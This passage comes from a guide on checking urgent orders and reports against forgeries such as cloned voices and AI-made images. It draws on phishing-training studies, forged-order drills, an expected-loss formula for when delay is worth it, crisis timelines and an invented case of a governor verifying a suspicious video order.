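The hospital's compulsory annual course made no measurable difference. Employees who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. Earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review found that people scored better on security quizzes right after a course, but the gains disappeared after four to five months, or after one month in one study. In another earlier experiment, people who received training did no better than those who received only a warning email, so a short reminder may provide most of the benefit.

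*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* reports a much larger effect: susceptibility fell 52% within six to eight months of simulated emails and immediate feedback. It also reports that its design did not remove every confounding factor. The hospital trial is better evidence of the effect's size because it compared trained and untrained people who received the same emails.

The content of the feedback also seems to matter. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one fake clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and seeing the training page still appeared to raise the risk of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that urged people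 to report suspicious messages largely removed this increase, as did pages about the emotions and mental shortcuts that attackers exploit. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made the increase slightly larger. For a ministry, this is a reason to favour practising the callback over studying examples of fakes.

Training also can't protect an office where one mistake is enough for an attack to succeed. In the hospital trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months. Suppose each of 50 officials has a 5% chance of acting on a forged order, and an attacker tries them all. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If every order also needs approval from a second official who makes mistakes independently, the chance that any given order succeeds falls to 0.25%, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 12%. A payment system that can't release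 money without two approvals is therefore likely to protect the office better than another training course.

### Testing with forged and genuine orders

A ministry can find out how well its own checks work by sending unannounced test orders. Half should be forged and half genuine, because an office that rejects everything would get a perfect score if all the orders were forged.

1. The minister consents in writing, and two controllers choose the dates.

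2. The controllers write forged and genuine orders of similar wording and urgency, all from the list that requires a second channel.

3. A controller waits where the order would take effect, such as the payments desk, and stops it there. Nobody should be able to cause harm by obeying.

4. Everyone has a code that ends the drill if a real emergency begins. The controllers warn outside offices that might otherwise react.

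5. The controllers record when the order arrived, when the official began to check, when an answer came and when the official decided.

6. They explain the result the same day.

The precautions are necessary because tests can cause confusion or false alarms. The company studied in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) sent simulated attacks to 14,733 employees, but cancelled a fake message from the chief executive after it caused confusion. Hawaii's false missile alert also began as a drill. Staff need to know that tests will happen, though not when, and that the results won't be used against them. The Californian hospital promised its employees that their scores would not affect their jobs.

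With one test per person each quarter, a ministry of 50 gets about 100 forged and 100 genuine test orders a year. In a hypothetical year, staff carry out 8 of the forged orders, a false acceptance rate of 8%. They reject 14 genuine orders or miss the deadline for them, a false rejection rate of 14%. Proper checks stop 68 of the other 92 forged orders. The log shows that the remaining 24 fail only because the voice sounds odd or the official is too busy to act. The ministry should count those 24 separately, because a better forgery would probably have worked.

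The controllers should report the median response time and the slowest tenth, with separate figures for nights and weekends, because an average can hide a night when nobody answered for two hours.

Small numbers limit what the ministry can conclude. Even if nobody accepts any of 100 forged orders, the true rate could still be about 3%. An apparent improvement may also only mean that the fake was easier to spot, since failure rates in the hospital trial ran from 1.8% for one email to 30.8% for another. To allow for this, the controllers can give two scripts to random halves of the staff and swap them in the next round. They still won't be able to detect a gain of a few points, because Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed more than 2,000 people per group to do that. But the ministry can find a dead telephone number or a deputy without a code in a single afternoon and fix the problem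 the next day.

### Fatigue and offended superiors

People can tire of routine verification. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which simulations and repeated warnings caused stress and security fatigue, although employees in other studies welcomed the exercises. Nearly every check will confirm a genuine order, so staff may come to see checking as a formality.

The workload depends mostly on the length of the list. If 50 officials each receive two listed orders a week, eight-minute callbacks take more than 13 hours of staff time a week, while 20-second one-time codes take about 33 minutes. An office can use codes for most checks and keep callbacks for failed codes and the most serious orders. The forged test orders also help, because they give people fakes to find.

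The other complaint is that checking a superior's identity is insulting. As with callbacks, applying the rule to everyone largely removes the insult, though this claim is based more on reasoning than on experiments. The rule loses this effect as soon as anyone is exempt. If the minister doesn't have to give a code, every check on her deputy seems personal again, and impostors know to imitate the minister.

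Even with a rule, some junior officials will still give way to a general. The minister can help by praising, in front of other staff, an official who has kept her waiting for a check. The controllers should also read the ordinary log between drills. When entries shrink to "confirmed", with no name or number, the list has probably grown too long or the procedure too slow.

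## Choosing and ordering the checks against the clock

Even a well-prepared office sometimes has less time than a check takes. An official with an urgent message can act at once and risk obeying a forgery, or check first and risk responding too late to a real emergency. A short calculation can help the official judge which risk is greater.

### When a check is worth the delay

The calculation uses four quantities:

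- p, the chance that the message is fake;
- q, the chance that the check catches a fake;
- L, the loss from acting on a fake;
- D(t), the loss from delaying a true message by t minutes.

An official who acts at once has an expected loss of p × L. One who checks first still loses L if the check misses a fake, and loses D(t) if the message is true, so the expected loss is p × (1 − q) × L + (1 − p) × D(t). Checking first is therefore better when

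p × q × L > (1 − p) × D(t)

Suppose p = 0.1, q = 0.9 and L = 1,000, with L measured in the same unit as the harm from delay. The left side is 90. If each minute of delay does 5 units of harm, the right side grows by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 a minute and reaches 90 after 20 minutes. An eight-minute callback is therefore worth making, but a two-hour trip would take too long.

The formula leaves out false rejection. If the check wrongly rejects 2% of true messages, and ignoring a true message causes a loss of 1,000, false rejection adds an expected 20 to the loss from delay. The limit then falls from 20 minutes to 16.

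### How uncertain p and L are

The limit depends heavily on two numbers that officials can only guess. With the same q and the same delay cost of 5 a minute, the longest worthwhile delays are:

| Chance of a fake | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 seconds | 2 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 10% | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 h 20 min |
| 50% | 18 minutes | 3 hours | 30 hours |

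Officials can't estimate p from known frauds. The fake Singaporean prime minister Beltran described shows that forgers attempt such calls, but nobody has counted the genuine ones.

It is easier to ask how large p must be for a check to be worthwhile. With L = 1,000, an eight-minute callback is worthwhile if p is above about 4%. A 20-second code is worthwhile if p is above about 0.2%, so it is worth using almost every time. An official who can't tell whether the chance of a fake is 5% or 20% can still see that the callback is justified.

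A forger can also choose the deadline. If staff skip checks whenever a message sounds urgent, forgers will make their messages sound urgent. Officials should therefore look for evidence of urgency outside the message, such as river gauge readings that show the water rising.

L depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates who approved a $35 million transfer after hearing the cloned voice of an executive the manager had spoken to before. The Philadelphia Fed also warns that attacks can now unfold in seconds or minutes, while many controls were designed for attacks that take hours or days. If a bank can hold a payment for an hour, L is much smaller, because a check that finishes after the official approves the payment can still stop it.

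### Holding steps

Reversible steps, such as fuelling buses while waiting for an answer, also reduce the cost of delay. Suppose preparing an evacuation this way costs 9, whether or not the order is genuine, and cuts the cost of delay from 5 a minute to 1. Checking first is then better if 90 > 0.9 × t + 9, so the limit rises from 20 minutes to 90.

American bomber crews took a step like this when they started their engines during the false alarm of 3 June 1980. Their headquarters alerted them less than two minutes after the first false display, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). It did so despite knowing the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers would survive if the attack was real. No bomber taxied or took off, and the alert ended after 33 minutes. A second false alarm on 6 June ended after 17 minutes.

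Holding steps can still alarm others. On 3 June, Pacific Command also began launching its airborne command post, which a rival could have mistaken for preparation to attack. An office should choose steps that it can easily reverse and that others are unlikely to misread.

Sometimes the reversible step is to act as if the message is true. In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in north-west England, a picture that was probably AI-made spread online and seemed to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which operates Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of it at 12:30 a.m. and immediately stopped trains over the bridge, according to Misbar (2025). Inspections kept trains off the bridge for about an hour and a half and delayed 32 services, 1News (2025) reported.

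Stopping the trains was reasonable even though the picture was fake. The false alarm caused some delays, but if the bridge had been broken, a few minutes' hesitation could have sent a train onto it. Hendy (2025), the British rail minister, told Parliament in *Railways* that response teams can also slow trains down, and that staff check drivers' reports, cameras and structural sensors while inspectors are on their way. Faster checks matter because a forger can repeat the trick, and thirty such pictures would close the line for 45 hours in total.

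### The checks side by side

In the table, (d) marks a documented time and (e) an estimate. The last column lists the attackers that the check normally stops.

| Check | Typical time | Served per hour | Preparation | Question answered | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code | 15–30 seconds (e) | 120 or more per official (e) | Lists handed over in person | Does the caller hold the secret? | Forger; account thief |
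| Code computed from the order | 1–2 minutes (e) | 30–60 per official (e) | Devices and keys | Did the key holder approve this exact text? | Forger; account thief; network controller, unless he blocks it |
| Callback | 7–9 minutes if both offices have staff on duty (e) | 7–8 per operator (e) | Paper directory, deputies | Does the sender's office confirm it? | Forger; account thief |
| Hotline | 3–5 minutes to send a message (d); 2 h 21 min for a full exchange in 1967 (d) | About 4 narrow questions per link (e) | Terminals, keys, staff day and night | Which office sent it? | Forger; account thief; network controller, unless he blocks it |
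| Courier | 3 h 45 min for 240 km by car (e) | About 1 nearby office per courier (e) | Trusted couriers, seals, tokens | Which office sent this letter? | Forger; account thief; network controller |
| Meeting | 30 minutes to arrange within one city (d) | 1–2 people per visitor (e) | People who know each other | Who is this, and does he seem free? | Forger; account thief; network controller |
| Call to someone at the site | 20 minutes for the Pentagon picture (d) | Up to 12 contacts per caller (e) | Registered contacts with codes | Is the report true? | Forger; account thief |
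| Team sent to the site | 90 minutes at Carlisle Bridge (d); 11 days for the "dirty bomb" sites (d) | 1 nearby site per team (e) | Transport, access, codes | Is the report true? | Forger; account thief; network controller, if the team can return in person |
| Three independent institutions | 10–20 minutes (e) | 3–6 reports per three callers (e) | Contacts, a list of who observes what | Is the report true? | Forger; account thief; some insiders |
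| Joint visit to a leader | 1–3 hours in a capital (e) | One leader, for many commanders (e) | Visitors from rival institutions | Is the leader alive and free? | Forger; account thief; network controller; some insiders |

Each office should replace the estimates with results from its own drills. The documented times may not be typical, since events usually become known because they went unusually well or badly.

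Officials can save time by checking only what would change the decision. If the dam keeper can see the water, it hardly matters who reported the flood. For an order to withdraw guards, it is very important to check who gave it and whether that person had the authority.

### Which check to start first

Officials should start the slowest check they might need first, or at least at the same time as the fast ones. If an official spends eight minutes on a callback and then sends a team on a 60-minute trip, the answer takes 68 minutes. Sending the team at once cuts that to 60, and the official can recall the team if the callback settles the matter.

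When one person does the checks in turn, the fastest reliable check usually comes first. A code that catches 80% of fakes in 20 seconds is a better start than a callback that catches 90% in eight minutes.

A passed check also makes the next one less valuable. If p is 10% and the caller gives a correct code that would have stopped 80% of fakes, the remaining chance of a fake is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.9), or about 2.2%. With L = 1,000 and a loss of 5 per minute of delay, a callback that catches 90% of the remaining fakes justifies only about four minutes of delay, so the official can skip it. With L = 10,000, it justifies about 40 minutes. This assumes the two checks don't share a weakness, such as both relying on a phone that could be stolen.

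### How much time real crises leave

A missile warning leaves the least time. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that Russian land-based missiles would reach the United States about 30 minutes after launch, and that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. Knight-Boyle cites an estimate of just under ten minutes, but even that leaves no time for a new inquiry. Satellites detect a launch almost at once, but ground radars pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch, so waiting for the radars uses about a third of the flight time. The United States cannot recall its own missiles once it fires them.

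Only a check that officers have prepared and rehearsed can be completed within minutes. On the night of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched two missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The US military convened an emergency conference. Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that he joined within a minute and that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

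It may be more practical to make waiting less dangerous than to speed up the check. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that the US Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) identify four ways to relieve the time pressure: gain more time, use the available time better, reduce the need to decide quickly, or give up the option of a quick launch. They reject the last because they think the option helps deter attacks, but they recommend making nuclear forces and their communications better able to survive an attack. If a president knows that enough submarines would survive to retaliate, D(t) is smaller, and it is easier to wait and see whether the warning is real.

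A fast bank run gives officials only hours to check evidence and act. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Spread over 24 hours, $40 billion is about $28 million a minute, so customers would have withdrawn about $560 million during a 20-minute check.

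A forged rumour could start such a run. A British study estimated that £10 of social media advertising for fake content could move up to £1 million in deposits, according to The Star's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). The estimate is based on average deposits, advertising prices and expected views, and has not been tested against a real run. A regulator can't rely on disproving the rumour, because a false rumour can still cause real withdrawals. It should ask the bank how much money has left and compare the answer with payment records held elsewhere.

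In a wildfire, the harm from each minute of delay can rise suddenly. During California's Camp Fire of 2018, reports of trapped people came in one hour and 24 minutes after the fire began. The first radio call to evacuate Paradise followed ten minutes later, according to ABC10's *'The plan was out the window'*. About 40,000 people had to leave the area. NIST's *Life Safety During the Camp Fire* found that drives that normally took 25 minutes took several hours, if the roads were passable at all. If delay does 5 units of harm a minute for the first ten minutes but 50 a minute once the roads jam, the 20-minute limit from the earlier example falls to 11 minutes.

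Issuing an order also takes time. In the Eaton fire near Los Angeles in January 2025, commanders recognised at 2:18 a.m. that the fire was spreading into north-western Altadena. At about 3:00 they passed on the zones to evacuate, and the orders were out by 3:25, according to Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026). The main fire front crossed into the western neighbourhoods at around 5:13, so issuing the orders took 67 of the 175 minutes between recognition and the front's arrival. Wind had grounded all aircraft, so commanders had no view from above.

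The review found no failure to order the evacuation sooner, but the county had commissioned that review, and an earlier one suggested that commanders had discussed the western area before midnight. Either way, an office that needs an hour to issue an order doesn't have time to finish its checks first, so it should draft the order and select the zones while it checks.

Coups leave officials minutes to a few hours to verify a message. In Spain in 1981, a general declared an emergency 22 minutes after the assault on parliament. In Berlin in 1944, the guard battalion completed its cordon two hours and 20 minutes after its commander was summoned. Either period is long enough for a callback, but plotters may capture the person who would answer, so officials should call the most exposed offices first.

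### Six hundred officials and one desk

A national emergency can prompt hundreds of officials to ask the same question at once. Suppose 600 officials want to know whether an order from the prime minister is genuine, and four operators at a central desk already have the answer. Each check takes three minutes, mostly to exchange codes and read out the order. Together the operators clear 80 checks an hour, so the last official waits 7.5 hours. If each check were a full eight-minute callback, the desk would need 20 hours.

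A calling tree is much faster. The desk calls three officials, each of them calls three more, and so on. Three calls of three minutes take nine minutes, so the rounds go as follows:

| Round | New officials reached | Total | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 min |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 18 min |
| 3 | 27 | 39 | 27 min |
| 4 | 81 | 120 | 36 min |
| 5 | 243 | 363 | 45 min |
| 6 | 237 | 600 | 54 min |

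The tree is fast because the officials share the work, but one person's mistake can spread to others. If an attacker deceives one of the three people in the first round, that person's whole branch, 200 of the 600 officials, can receive the wrong answer, while someone deceived in the last round misleads nobody else.

Unanswered calls cause a similar problem. If each official has a 10% chance of missing the call and nobody takes over the list of an official who misses it, the chance that the message reaches a given official in the last round is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Each caller therefore needs the number of each person they call and the three names that person would call next.

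The best protection against a deceived caller is a code that the desk computes from the full text and that every official can check, so that no one in the tree can change the message unnoticed. If officials can't check such a code, the desk can call ten of the 600 at random and ask what they have heard. Four operators can make the calls in nine minutes. If a third of the tree has been misled, the chance that all ten have the right message is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%, but ten calls would probably miss an error that affected only four people.

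### Swamping the desk with false queries

An attacker who can't deceive the desk may still be able to keep it busy. He can phone in fake queries, or send suspicious orders to hundreds of officials, who then follow the rules and call the desk to check them. The second method is harder to stop because every caller is a real official.

Suppose the desk can answer 80 queries an hour and normally gets 60. If an attacker adds 40 an hour, the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After three hours, 60 people are waiting, and a new caller waits 45 minutes. If the attacker adds 340 an hour, the desk can answer only one in five callers, and a query about a genuine order to evacuate a hospital may wait behind queries about copies of the same fake.

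To limit the damage, the desk can ask each caller for a code at the start. This takes about 15 seconds, so one operator can screen 240 callers an hour and turn outsiders away. If many officials ask about the same message, the desk can send one authenticated answer to everyone. It can also keep one operator free for orders that would be dangerous to delay. This operator must still check each order, or the attacker will label his forgeries urgent.

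Many fakes can also make staff doubt real warnings, so officials who receive many forged evacuation orders should record that those orders are forged, without treating this as evidence that the river is safe.

### A governor at 02:10

In this invented case, the governor of a province 240 km from the capital receives a video on a messaging app at 02:10. In it, the interior minister appears to order him to hand over the regional police by 03:00 to a colonel he has never met, and to tell nobody.

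He thinks there is a 30% chance that the video is fake. Handing armed police to the wrong person would be very hard to undo, so he sets L, the harm from doing so, at 10,000. He sets the harm from delaying a genuine order at 20 a minute. A check that catches 90% of fakes is then worth waiting up to 193 minutes for. If he put the chance of a fake at 5%, the check would still be worth waiting almost 24 minutes for, which is long enough for a code and a callback.

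The first five minutes:

- 02:10: He saves the video and does not reply. The office's list of orders that always need a second channel includes this one.
- 02:11: He wakes his deputy and the duty officer, and writes down the order, the time and the route by which it came.
- 02:12: He calls the police chief, and they exchange codes. The chief will keep command, lock the armoury and accept no new superior for now. Patrols and emergency calls continue.
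- 02:13: The duty officer calls the interior ministry's duty desk on a number from the paper directory. The deputy calls a neighbouring governor through another telephone company.
- 02:14: The governor asks two trusted colleagues to get a car ready in case the calls fail.

The first hour:

- 02:19: The duty clerk at the ministry gives the correct one-time code but finds no such order in the log. The governor guesses that this answer is 95% likely if the video is fake and 10% likely if it is genuine, since a minister might act without telling the desk. The chance of a fake rises from 30% to about 80%. He asks the clerk to put the question to the minister.
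- 02:24: The neighbouring governor has received a similar video that names another colonel. A forger might be working through a list, but a real minister might also be taking control of the police in every region, so this settles little.
- 02:30: A legal adviser finds that the minister can take over regional police only with a written order that the prime minister has also signed. The governor now has a lawful reason to refuse even if the video is real.
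- 02:40: The prime minister's office, on a listed number, says that the prime minister has signed no such order.
- 02:48: Someone with the minister's voice rings. The governor hangs up and reaches her through the ministry's desk. She gives her own code, with no duress signal, and denies sending the video.
- 03:00: The deadline passes. He tells the police chief and the neighbouring governor what he has learned and from whom, and arranges another call at 03:30.

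If the minister had confirmed the order instead, the police chief would still have asked for the written version with both signatures. While waiting, he could have listed keys, weapons and staff so that a lawful handover could begin as soon as the written order arrived.

On the first day, the governor still mainly doubts whether the minister was free to speak, because the absence of a duress signal proves little. A former colleague of hers leaves at 03:30 and can see her at about 06:45. Others find out whether the colonel exists and whether his troops are moving. The governor warns the remaining regions over authenticated channels, sends the original video to a forensic laboratory and replaces the codes he used on open lines.

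The night and day duty officers go through the log together before the shift changes. Hawaii's false missile alert followed a misunderstanding between the midnight and day supervisors, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser article *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

### If the telephone network is also suspect

Now suppose that both ministry numbers reach the same unfamiliar man, who can't give the code. The governor should treat every telephone answer as coming from one possible attacker, however many offices seem to answer. One-time codes are no longer enough against such an attacker, so the governor should accept only answers with a code computed from their full text.

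The cars leave at 02:20 instead of waiting for the calls to fail. One goes to the neighbouring governor, 80 km away. At 80 km/h, with a 15-minute conversation, it is back at 04:35, within the 193 minutes. The other goes to the capital and can't bring back an answer until about 08:45. That is too late under his original estimate of the chance of a fake, but if other evidence raises that chance to 80%, he can wait up to 30 hours.

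Meanwhile, the governor asks the police chief to come to his office. An attacker who can impersonate the minister can also impersonate the governor, so the two agree in person that the chief will obey no telephone order, even in the governor's voice, unless it comes with a code computed from the order. The chief posts officers with radios on the main road and at the railway station to look for the colonel's troops. The governor also tries a satellite telephone at a foreign consulate, which may reach an embassy in the capital without using the national network.

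He gives the chief a signed order to keep command until one of them receives a lawful written instruction and verifies it in person. If the attacker cuts every line before the first car returns, the police will still know whom to obey.
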